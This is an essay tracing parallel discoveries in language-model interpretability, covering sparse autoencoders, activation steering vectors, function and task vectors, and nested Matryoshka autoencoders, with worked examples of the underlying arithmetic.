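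"Tied" means that the encoder and decoder use the same directions, as in the example above. This is a problem when two directions are close together, as legal text and poetry are. An input containing only three units of legal text would give a reading of 2.68 for poetry. With untied weights, the encoder can tilt its poetry detector away from legal text while the decoder keeps the original direction, and Bricken and colleagues saw their autoencoders learning to do this. Cunningham and colleagues found that tying the weights did no harm on the residual stream, but that untying them kept more working features on MLP layers. The two teams' different choices therefore seem to come mostly from which part of the model each studied, and hardly at all from how they thought about the problem.

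The two teams differed more substantially in how they handled dead features. During training, some features stop responding to any input, and further training cannot revive them. Anthropic's team checked for dead features at four points in each run. To make each one useful, they reset it to point towards an input that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly. Cunningham's team had no such fix, and their results on the MLP layers suffered. In an autoencoder with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to interpret. That left fewer usable features than neurons, when the aim was to find more.

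Whether the teams made the same discovery depends on how we describe it. A reasonable description would be "train a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty on a language model's activations, and get directions that are easier to interpret than its neurons". Both papers fit that description. If we add "and recover more features than neurons from an MLP layer", only Anthropic's does. If we describe only the algorithm, the December 2022 report also fits, and it came out nine months before either paper.

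The looser description matters most here, because the algorithm is what people usually mean when they call this case a multiple discovery.

### Who knew what, and when

Members of all three groups have written about how their work was related. Huben traced both teams' work to the December report, while Bricken and colleagues trace the September team's "parallel investigation" to *Toy Models*. Bricken and colleagues also write that Sharkey and his co-authors deserve credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one option among several. In a later comment on the report, Sharkey described the two papers as parallel works that used the method the report had identified, and guessed that the report saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months.

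These accounts give the same order of events and agree that the two teams worked separately in 2023. They don't establish whether Anthropic got the autoencoder from the December report or was already working toward it.

The first person Sharkey and his co-authors thank for comments in their acknowledgments is Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper. They also cite a 2022 paper by Bricken and others, which found that autoencoders learn sparse features when trained to reconstruct inputs with added noise. In an appendix, they tested that approach on their artificial data and found that it worked nearly as well as the L1 penalty.

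Bricken joined Anthropic in January 2023, according to his CV, a few weeks after the report came out. Anthropic's contribution statement credits him with having "initially implemented and advocated for sparse autoencoders" there. So he knew the method had worked on artificial data before he brought it to the company.

This doesn't show that he got the idea from Conjecture. Sparse autoencoders were an old tool, his own research was about sparse representations, and he clearly had some influence on the report himself. The Anthropic team also spent a long time trying to train models without superposition. They gave up when Brian Chen, one of the authors, produced models whose neurons usually fired one at a time but still had several meanings each. They also tried classical sparse coding methods and found that these overfitted. Someone just copying the December report would have had no reason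 to do most of this.

Still, the case fails the test for independence. *Toy Models* is a shared source in the strict sense, because both teams took the problem from it in the form they solved. The September and October papers are therefore parallel work from a shared source at best. The teams also had some contact. Adam Jermyn, one of Anthropic's authors, gave feedback on an earlier version of the September paper, and the Anthropic team thanks Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Ewart for comments on the October paper. This contact probably came late, given how surprised both teams were.

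Compared with the December report, Anthropic's work belongs in a lower grade of independence, work informed by contact. It may not qualify even for that grade. If Bricken advocated the method mainly because of the draft he had read, it was discovered once, in December 2022, and two teams developed it. An email with his comments on the draft, or dated code from Anthropic's early experiments, could settle this.

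### What the researchers had trained in

The route to the method runs through computational neuroscience, the study of how brains process information, on both sides.

Bricken designed his own undergraduate major at Duke, "Minds and Machines", which combined computer science, neuroscience, statistics and biology. His Harvard doctorate was in systems biology, and his thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), treats sparsity as a property that brains and AI share. From September 2022 to January 2023 he was a visitor at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where he worked with Bruno Olshausen, whose papers with David Field had introduced sparse coding as a theory of vision. Bricken read Conjecture's draft during this visit.

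Sharkey's CV (2021) starts with preclinical medicine and neuroscience at Cambridge. After a spell at the World Health Organization, he took a master's degree in data analytics at Glasgow and then studied neural systems and computation in Zurich. In 2019 he wrote a twelve-part guide to neuroscience for AI researchers.

Beren Millidge took a similar path. Millidge's *My PhD experience* (2023) describes an undergraduate degree in psychology, with some neuroscience and almost no programming, followed by a master's in AI at Edinburgh. Millidge's website lists a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience, also at Edinburgh, and a postdoctoral position in computational neuroscience at Oxford. Millidge joined Conjecture in September 2022, the month *Toy Models* came out. Dan Braun, third author on the December report, describes working on interpretability at Conjecture as a research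 engineer and doesn't mention a degree.

The person who introduced the sparse autoencoder on each team had studied neuroscience, and one of the two had read the other's draft. This case therefore can't show that the field would have found the method without computational neuroscience.

It can't show that computational neuroscience was needed, either. For his Glasgow dissertation, Sharkey generated artificial cancer genomes and tested whether certain algorithms could recover the mutation patterns he had mixed together. One of the algorithms was non-negative matrix factorization, a relative of sparse coding. The experiment in the December report has almost the same design. A statistician with no interest in neuroscience could have learned this approach, and perhaps Sharkey's training in data analysis mattered more than his training in neuroscience.

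Anthropic had also recognized the task as sparse coding before Bricken arrived. Chris Olah, who suggested the toy model and drafted most of the 2022 paper, has no undergraduate degree, according to the title of a 2021 interview by the careers organization 80,000 Hours. But his team acknowledged advice from three outside academics on how the results connected to their fields. Two of them, Alex Dimakis and Piotr Indyk, had published on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The third, Dan Yamins, is a computational neuroscientist.

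The September team's training is harder to establish. The paper lists affiliations with EleutherAI, the MATS training program and the Bristol AI Safety Centre for Cunningham, Riggs and Ewart, and none for Huben. These affiliations don't show what any of them had studied. MATS's page on the paper lists Cunningham as a fellow, so he was working under a mentor. If none of the four had studied neuroscience, that would be decent evidence that people without that training could develop the method once it had been published. We wouldn't learn much about the original idea, because Sharkey supervised them.

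### Earlier arrivals

Researchers had applied sparse coding to the internals of neural networks several times before 2022. The first cases that Bricken and colleagues list involve word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words in language software. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues, in 2015, and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, in 2018, both used sparse coding to find meaningful directions in these embeddings. Arora's group, who were theoretical computer scientists, showed that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is close to a weighted sum of embeddings for its separate meanings, which is very similar to superposition as described four years later. Also in 2018, Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable directions in word embeddings.

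The work on word embeddings is better evidence that neuroscientists weren't needed than anything that happened in 2023. Researchers in language processing had already applied the same tool to a network's representations to make them interpretable. But embeddings are an easier target because each word has just one, whereas a language model's activations change with every sentence. Other people applied the method to those activations.

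In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun were the first to apply sparse coding to a language model, using the residual stream of a 12-layer model. This was a year before *Toy Models*, so they didn't get the problem from Anthropic. Theirs is therefore the most independent arrival at sparse coding for this kind of model and, through Olshausen, the one most closely tied to neuroscience. Cunningham and colleagues note how similar it was to their own approach. The main differences are that Yun's group used classical sparse coding instead of an autoencoder and, according to Bricken and colleagues, looked for fewer directions than the model had dimensions, which means it wasn't trying to undo superposition.

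Olshausen helped to found sparse coding and co-wrote the 2021 paper. He also co-wrote a 2019 paper, cited by Elhage and colleagues, on storing several whole models in superposition in one network. He worked with Bricken just before Bricken moved to Anthropic, and he commented on the October paper. Counting the papers of 2021, 2022 and 2023 as independent discoveries would overlook that he had some connection to most of them.

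Computer vision had a parallel line of work. Thomas Fel and colleagues showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that several existing ways of finding visual concepts in a network's activations were special cases of dictionary learning, another name for learning the directions in sparse coding. They first posted the paper in June 2023, before either of the language papers. It cites a survey of sparse modeling for images, so the group had a route to the idea through image processing. The current version also cites *Toy Models* and Anthropic's October paper. The October paper didn't exist in June, so we can't tell from the reference list what the group had read when it began.

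It seems that people outside one small circle could have thought of the technique. Few people had a strong reason to use it on the inner layers of language models until 2022, when *Toy Models* supplied one. An interim report, several replications and two full papers followed within fifteen months.

### What the agreement did not establish

The two teams had found a procedure that others could repeat. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, trained his own autoencoder on another one-layer model and also found that many of its features were interpretable. It is much less certain whether the features belong to the language model rather than to the text or the autoencoder.

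Some of the evidence for doubt was in Anthropic's own appendix. Both teams scored their features with a test that OpenAI had developed. In this test, a language model reads text that activates a feature and describes the feature. A language model then uses only that description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other text, and more accurate predictions give a higher score. Anthropic's team ran the test on features from their trained model and from a copy with randomized weights, which had learned nothing. The features from the randomized model had a higher median score.

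This seems to be because many of the randomized model's features responded to only one word, which makes them very easy to describe and predict. Even a random network gives different words different activations, and an autoencoder can detect those differences. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues studied this more thoroughly in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Across a range of model sizes and layers, they found that autoencoders trained on random and trained models scored similarly on automated interpretation and on the usual measures of autoencoder quality.

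That result casts more doubt on the automated score than on the features, because other tests do distinguish the trained model from the randomized one. When Anthropic's team scored features by hand, on a scale that included their effects on the model's output, the trained model's features scored higher. The team also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to judge from a feature's description whether particular words were likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for the typical feature of the trained model, but only 50% of the time for the randomized one, no better than guessing. But the September paper relied heavily on the automated score for its claim that features are easier to interpret than neurons, so the teams' agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

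A second doubt is whether there is one correct set of features to find. Anthropic's team trained two language models that differed only in their random starting points, then trained an autoencoder on each. They matched every feature from the first with its closest counterpart in the second, and the median correlation was an encouraging 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But in 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tried a test that should have been easier to pass, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They kept the language model and the data the same and changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty, which both teams used in 2023, were more consistent than newer designs, although they also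 varied.

Researchers also choose the number of features. As an autoencoder gets larger, broad features split into narrow ones, a problem that nested sparse autoencoders were later designed to address. Anthropic's team found hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. Cunningham's team varied the strength of the penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no clear best point. They took this as some evidence that there may be no single correct way to divide the activations.

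Finally, agreement between the September and October papers couldn't have exposed mistakes built into their shared method, because both teams had minimized the same loss. The L1 penalty in that loss makes strengths too small, and Sharkey reported in his later comment that researchers had seen this in practice.

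## Steering models by adding a vector, 2022 to 2023

Between May 2022 and October 2023, at least eight groups published ways of changing what a language model writes by altering its activations while it runs, most of them by adding a vector. This case is harder to sort out than the sparse autoencoder one because no single paper had defined the problem. Some groups wanted control over writing style, some wanted safer models, and others were studying how models learn from examples in a prompt.

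### The operation, and where the vector comes from

Steering leaves the model's weights alone. The model processes its text as usual up to some layer, the researcher adds a vector to the activations there, and the remaining layers carry on from the altered numbers:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector at the chosen layer, $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector and $c$ sets its strength. Researchers mostly choose the layer and the strength by trying several of each. The methods differ in how they find $\mathbf{v}$.

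Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, searched for a vector that would make a small model, GPT-2, produce one particular sentence. They started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes small steps towards a better score:

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathbf{z})$$

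The best vector $\mathbf{z}$ makes each word $x_t$ of the sentence as likely as possible, given the words before it. Every sentence needs its own search, which is slow. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vector for a new sentence. With enough of the difference added, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty".

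Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, did without the search. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at the same layer each time, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{h}_+ - \mathbf{h}_-$$

The subtraction removes much of what the two prompts share, such as being a single English word at the start of a text. One pair of prompts can be enough to make a steering vector.

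Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one word to another. For each of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether an answer is true. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and added $\alpha\sigma\boldsymbol{\theta}$ to the output of each. Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is a direction for truth, $\sigma$ is how much the head's activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. For $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ they tried both the probe's weights and the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.

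Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, brought many such techniques together. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the approach into reading, which means finding a concept in the activations, and control, which means changing the activations to steer the model. To find a concept, Zou and colleagues usually collected pairs of activations, took the differences, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the line along which the differences vary most. For control, they got stronger effects by running each new input through the model with two opposite instructions and using the difference between those two runs. They also tried removing a concept, by subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along its direction:

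$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

These methods all find the same line in a simple two-neuron example. Suppose two true answers give the activations (3, 1) and (7, 5), and false answers to the same two questions give (1, 1) and (5, 5). Subtracting one pair, as Turner's team would, gives (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). The averages are (5, 3) for true answers and (3, 3) for false ones, so their difference is also (2, 0). PCA on the two differences finds the same horizontal line once we flip the sign of one of them, since they are otherwise identical and have no variation. PCA doesn't determine which direction along the line means "true", so we need a few labelled examples to decide.

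Fully training a probe would give a different direction, (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first. The result is 2 for both true answers and 0 for both false ones, so this direction separates them perfectly. The first number alone does not, because one false answer has a 5 there and one true answer has only a 3.

The probe's direction is better for reading, but not necessarily for steering. Adding the difference between averages, (2, 0), to the false answers turns (1, 1) into (3, 1) and (5, 5) into (7, 5), which are activations the model produces for true answers. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), to (1, 1) gives (2, 0), which the probe would classify as true but which doesn't match any activation the model produced. Something like this may explain Li and colleagues' results on LLaMA-7B. On a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, the model got 30.5%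 without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's direction and 42.3% with the difference between averages.

The example also shows why steering strength matters. Adding ten times (2, 0) to (1, 1) gives (21, 1), which is far from anything the later layers have processed.

### What the vectors could do

Subramani and colleagues showed that adding one well-chosen vector can strongly control a model's output. When they added the vector at the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers, the model reproduced the target sentences almost perfectly, scoring at least 99.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap. The score was only 34 when they added it at the input layer, and below 7 just before the output. Later groups also had the most success in the early and middle layers.

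In one test, Turner and colleagues used a wedding vector on GPT-2-XL, a larger version of the same model, and had it continue "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times. At the best layer, over 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the vector. The vector hardly affected the model's answers to general knowledge questions. But the researchers spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model write French without finding one, and they couldn't get it to follow conditional instructions, such as adding a special phrase whenever it mentioned a goose.

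They also tried to make OPT, a language model from Meta, less toxic. Its toxicity score fell by about a sixth, from .134 to .112. But its disfluency score (higher means less natural text) rose from 8.9 to 13.8, which outweighs the drop in toxicity for most purposes.

Li and colleagues reported raising the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Those figures combine truthfulness with informativeness, so that a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Alpaca's score for truthfulness alone rose by a similar amount, from 32.7% to 66.6%.

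Other results in the same paper were more modest. Vicuna, another tuned model, rose from 55.6% to 88.6% on truthfulness but only from 51.5% to 74.0% on the combined score, which implies that its answers became less informative. When Alpaca had to pick the true answer from a list, its accuracy rose by only about four percentage points. Plain LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% with example questions and answers in the prompt, 43.5% with steering based on the same amount of data, and 51.4% with both.

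Zou and colleagues reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the groups used different models and measured different things.

### Who knew about whom

Turner's team published first, in a blog post on 13 May 2023, and Li and colleagues at Harvard followed with a preprint on 6 June. Turner's team later wrote that Li's team had "independently developed a similar method". Turner's team had the most to gain from claiming that the others had copied them, so their statement is some evidence that the discoveries were independent.

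The first version of the Harvard paper cites Turner's post in a sentence about using steering vectors to change writing style, so the Harvard team knew of the post by June. But they had submitted their paper to the NeurIPS conference, where the deadline for full papers was 17 May, four days after the post appeared. They could hardly have trained a thousand probes, compared several kinds of direction and tested three models in that time.

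The idea could still have reached them earlier in two ways. First, in March 2023, Turner's team had published a vector for a small network that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. They computed it by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the mouse behaved much as if the cheese weren't there. Second, both teams thanked Chris Olah and Neel Nanda for discussions or feedback.

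Kenneth Li's earlier work could also have influenced Turner's team. Li had helped to show that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the state of the board, and that editing its activations changes its moves. Nanda then found that adding or subtracting simple vectors was enough to change the moves, and Turner's team discussed that result in their post.

None of this shows that either team took the method from the other. By the grades used earlier, the two are probably parallel work from a shared source, because both cite Subramani and colleagues, who had already steered a frozen language model by adding a vector. But the shared source is uncertain, since a citation shows only what a team knew when it published, and Turner's team seems to have come to language models from its work on the maze.

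The case of Zou and colleagues is much clearer. In the first version of their paper, they describe Turner's series of posts and the Harvard paper, and introduce their own methods with the words "Building on this line of work". Turner and colleagues write in a later version of their own paper that Zou's team "followed our work". Zou's team drew on the earlier work, and nobody involved seems to have claimed otherwise.

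Commenters under Turner's post questioned how new the method was. Dan Hendrycks, who later became the last-named author of the Zou paper, was among the first. He wanted a fuller comparison with a method that Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues had published in December 2022. Ilharco's group fine-tuned a model on a task, subtracted its old weights from its new ones, and used the difference to add or remove the ability. Turner replied that his team changed activations rather than weights and needed no fine-tuning. Another commenter thought this made little difference, arguing that ideas that work on weights usually work on activations too, and that taking an average is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent.

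The point about averages is correct, and we can check it with the four answers above. A probe that starts with all its weights at zero gives every answer a 50% chance of being true. Its first correction is therefore half the sum of the true activations minus half the sum of the false ones:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10, 6) - \tfrac{1}{2}(6, 6) = (2, 0)$$

That is exactly the difference between the averages. But as training continues, the probe turns towards (1, −1), and in the Harvard team's experiments the fully trained direction steered much less well.

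Who discovered steering therefore depends on how it is defined. If it means controlling a frozen language model by adding a vector to its activations, Subramani and colleagues did it a year before the others. If the vector must also be calculated directly from the model's activations on contrasting text, only Turner's team and the Harvard team qualify, because Subramani and colleagues found their vectors through a search. Turner's team said that they were not the first to steer language models by adding vectors, only the first to do it without using optimization to find them.

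### Older vector arithmetic

Long before 2022, researchers were familiar with subtracting one vector from another to isolate a concept. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that if they took the word embedding for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", the result was close to the embedding for "queen".

Researchers who built image generators used the same method a few years later. They averaged the internal vectors for smiling faces, subtracted the average for unsmiling ones, and added the difference to make a new face smile. Tom White described such a smile vector in 2016 and warned that it also made faces look less masculine unless the two sets had the same balance of men and women. A steering vector for a language model has the same weakness, because it captures every difference between the two sets of text, including those the researcher didn't intend.

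The other ingredient was intervening in a language model while it writes. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues did this in 2019 with what they called plug-and-play language models. A separate classifier detected whether the text had a given attribute, such as positive sentiment, and they used its gradients to shift the model's activations toward that attribute. Subramani and colleagues cite this work, Turner and colleagues call it an early antecedent, and Li and colleagues trace the idea of perturbing activations back to it.

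By 2019, anyone could have read about both halves of the method. Word-vector arithmetic was too widely known by 2023 to count as a shared source. Plug-and-play models are a better candidate because they supplied something more specific.

More than three years passed between the plug-and-play paper and Turner's post, although the experiment takes only minutes on a small model. This makes it less clear that steering was overdue and that someone was bound to find it. Turner's team were puzzled that it worked. Nobody had trained GPT-2 to handle mixed activations from two texts, and most computer programs would crash if someone added numbers to their memory while they were running.

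### Function vectors and task vectors

Two more groups found something similar in October 2023 while studying in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will usually answer "Yellow" without being told to name colors.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, came to this from statistical learning theory, which describes learning as choosing one function from a set of possible ones. They wanted to know whether a model compresses its examples into a single vector that specifies the function. They gave the model several examples followed by a dummy word and recorded the activation at the last arrow, at an intermediate layer. Then they gave it a new word with no examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with the recorded one.

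Across 18 tasks, inserting the vector without the examples preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the model had with the examples in its prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, the model kept only 10 to 20%. The vector could also override examples. In one test, the prompt showed the model how to give the next letter of the alphabet, but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for capitalizing letters. The model gave the capital 77% of the time.

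In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues began with an experiment very close to Turner's. They averaged GPT-J's activations over many prompts that asked for antonyms and added the average to a prompt with no examples. GPT-J then gave correct antonyms up to 24.3% of the time.

To do better, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples taught nothing, then restored one head at a time to its usual average output and measured how much more likely the right answer became. Ten of GPT-J's 448 heads stood out. A function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on a task:

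$$\mathbf{v}_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar{\mathbf{a}}_j^{\,t}$$

where $A$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on task $t$. Adding it to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. For Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, accuracy went from 8.2% to 83.8%.

They also repeated Mikolov's trick with tasks instead of words. They took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the vector for naming the capital of the first country and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last country, and it did so 60% of the time. With ten ordinary examples in the prompt instead, the model was right 32% of the time. Many other combinations worked badly, including the one for translating the last word into French, which was right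 6% of the time.

Function vectors fit the first base description of steering, because Todd and colleagues add a vector to a frozen model's activations. Task vectors don't quite fit, because Hendel and colleagues replace the activation instead. Neither group subtracts the activations of a contrasting prompt. But the two groups were probably studying the same phenomenon. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) presents them as alternative accounts of how a model stores a task, one based on a few attention heads and the other on the model's overall state. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the two methods seem to extract similar representations.

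The function vector preprint appeared on 23 October, and the task vector preprint, by Hendel and colleagues, appeared the next day. The task vector result was probably several months old by then, because the paper went to EMNLP, a conference whose submissions closed in June. The task vector preprint doesn't mention the function vector paper. It names as concurrent a paper by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who had found that a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model also turns "China" into "Beijing". An early version of the function vector paper doesn't discuss task vectors, but a later version calls them concurrent and independent. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) lists a third concurrent method, in-context vectors.

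The function vector group had closer ties to the people working on steering than its early references suggest. Its senior author, David Bau, had co-written Kenneth Li's Othello paper. In August 2023, Bau and Arnab Sen Sharma, another member of the group, published a paper with Martin Wattenberg and Evan Hernandez on how models store facts. Wattenberg also co-wrote the Harvard steering paper, and both Turner's team and the Harvard team cite Hernandez's method of editing activations. Todd and colleagues thank Hernandez in a later version of the function vector paper. They also thank the Center for AI Safety, where several of Zou's co-authors worked, but that was for computing time and isn't evidence that the groups shared ideas.

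Hendel and colleagues have fewer visible ties to the others and started from a different question. Theirs is probably the most independent discovery in the group, although their method also differs most from steering. They took the name "task vector" from Ilharco, who used it for a difference between weights, and they say that they mean something else by it. Counting discoveries by searching for names would therefore give the wrong result here.

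### What the groups had trained in, and what they wanted

| Group | Where its members worked | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Allen Institute for AI; Arrive Bio | Control over sentences and style |
| Turner and colleagues | SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers; University of Bristol; Arb Research; independent | A cheap way to change a model's behavior, and perhaps its goals |
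| Li and colleagues | Harvard | More truthful answers |
| Zou and colleagues | Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and others | Monitoring and controlling honesty, power-seeking and other traits |
| Hendel and colleagues | Tel Aviv University; Google | A theory of in-context learning |
| Todd and colleagues | Northeastern University | The mechanism behind in-context learning |

The researchers differed more in their aims than in their training. Nearly everyone whose background is easy to find had worked in machine learning or another area of computer science. Turner earned his doctorate in computer science at Oregon State University, where he studied power-seeking in reinforcement learning, which helps explain why his team began with a simulated mouse in a maze.

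The Harvard group's backgrounds are more mixed. Wattenberg's doctorate is in mathematics, and Fernanda Viégas studied graphic design and art history before a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab. Both were well known for data visualization. They had also helped develop a method, published in 2018, for finding the directions that represent human concepts in image classifiers, and Wattenberg co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*. So the group didn't need Turner's or Subramani's work to get the idea that concepts are directions.

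Zou and colleagues are the only group to present their work as inspired by neuroscience. They argue that AI researchers should study models using what they call the Hopfieldian view of the brain, in which thinking comes from patterns of activity across populations of neurons, rather than the Sherringtonian view, in which it comes from connections between individual neurons. Their procedure for finding directions, Linear Artificial Tomography, follows the steps of a brain-scanning study by presenting stimuli, recording the activity, and then fitting a simple model to it. They also recommend removing a direction to see what the model can no longer do, much as neuroscientists learn from brain damage.

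At least one of the 21 authors, Sanmi Koyejo, had worked on methods for analyzing brain scans as a postdoctoral researcher. But neuroscience can't have been necessary for steering, because the other teams were already doing it and Zou's team knew their work. The field would very probably have had steering by the middle of 2023 without anyone trained in cognitive neuroscience. Neuroscience may have been more useful for designing tests.

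This conclusion is firmer than the one the sparse autoencoder case allowed, because there the person who introduced the method on each side had studied neuroscience. The Harvard paper is the best evidence. Turner's team is slightly weaker evidence, because some of their ideas about how goals form in a network came from shard theory, which Turner had helped to develop and which borrows from the neuroscience of reward. But borrowing those ideas took reading rather than training in neuroscience, and the subtraction doesn't depend on them.

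The case suggests that discovering the method did not require an interest in safety. Subramani and colleagues wanted to rewrite restaurant reviews, and they had both the vector addition and the arithmetic a year before the alignment researchers. The alignment researchers added a much quicker procedure and a reason to try it on traits such as honesty. Every group had some training in machine learning, so the case can't show that such training was unnecessary.

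### Where steering stands now

Steering has become a standard research tool, but it has not replaced simpler ways of controlling a model. In 2025, *AxBench*, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared the main methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Prompting steered the models better than any other existing method, and fine-tuning came second. Taking the difference between average activations was among the best ways to detect a concept, while sparse autoencoders did poorly at both steering and detection. In the Harvard team's earlier tests on LLaMA-7B, putting example questions in the prompt had also worked better than adding the vector. Both Gemma models are small, so the ranking may not hold for the largest models of 2026.

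A vector that works on average can also fail on particular inputs. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the effect of steering varied widely across inputs, and that for some concepts steering failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. Joschka Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that vectors often pushed individual answers opposite to the intended direction. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired examples pointed in similar directions. In the two-neuron example, both pairs gave (2, 0), so their average was also (2, 0). If one pair had given (2, 0) and the other (0, 2), the average would have been (1, 1), which matches neither.

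Researchers have found that steering vectors can do some things prompts can't. Some now add the vectors during training instead of afterwards, which is called preventative steering.

The findings on function and task vectors have held up, but not on every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that function vectors transferred a task to prompts without examples on other models, but not on Google's Gemma 3 models. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes the mechanism behind task vectors as poorly understood, and conjectures that the model forms a task vector as a weighted sum of the examples in its prompt.

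The method for building function vectors is still unsettled. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests a way of choosing attention heads without the search through interventions that Todd and colleagues used. It also builds the vector from the difference between each head's output and its predicted average, whereas Todd and colleagues added up the raw outputs. This makes function vectors more like the steering vectors of 2023, which were already built from differences.

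## Nested sparse autoencoders and inoculation prompting, 2024 to 2025

In December 2024, two groups posted the same improvement to sparse autoencoders about a week apart, and both called it a Matryoshka SAE. In October 2025, two other groups released papers on the same day about a training method that both called inoculation prompting. These cases are easier to judge than the case of steering because the researchers noticed the coincidences and wrote about them at the time.

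### How a larger dictionary loses broad features

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions called its dictionary. In larger dictionaries, broad features tend to split into narrow ones, as Anthropic's team had seen with the word "the". In September 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a less obvious problem, feature absorption, in which the broad feature survives but stops responding in particular cases.

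Noa Nabeshima found an example in a small language model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 features had one that responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the most similar feature often didn't respond to Lily and Sue, because each of those names had its own feature. Someone who looked only at the broad feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

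The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model marks female words with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the word is "Lily", so that "Lily" has the activation vector (1, 1). An autoencoder can rebuild this vector from one unit of each feature, for a total strength of 2. Or it can turn the female feature off and learn (0.71, 0.71) as its direction for "Lily", which rebuilds the vector alone at a strength of 1.41. If the L1 penalty is 0.1 per unit of strength, the total penalty is 0.20 for the first solution and 0.14 for the second. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, so training favors the second, in which the female feature is off for "Lily".

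### Making the small dictionary work alone

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in order and has to rebuild every input several times. It first uses only the features at the front of the list, then a longer stretch of the list, and finally the whole dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the errors:

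$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \Big(\mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes, and the inner sum includes only the first $m$ features. The last term is a standard addition that discourages dead features. This version has no L1 penalty because it limits the average number of active features directly.

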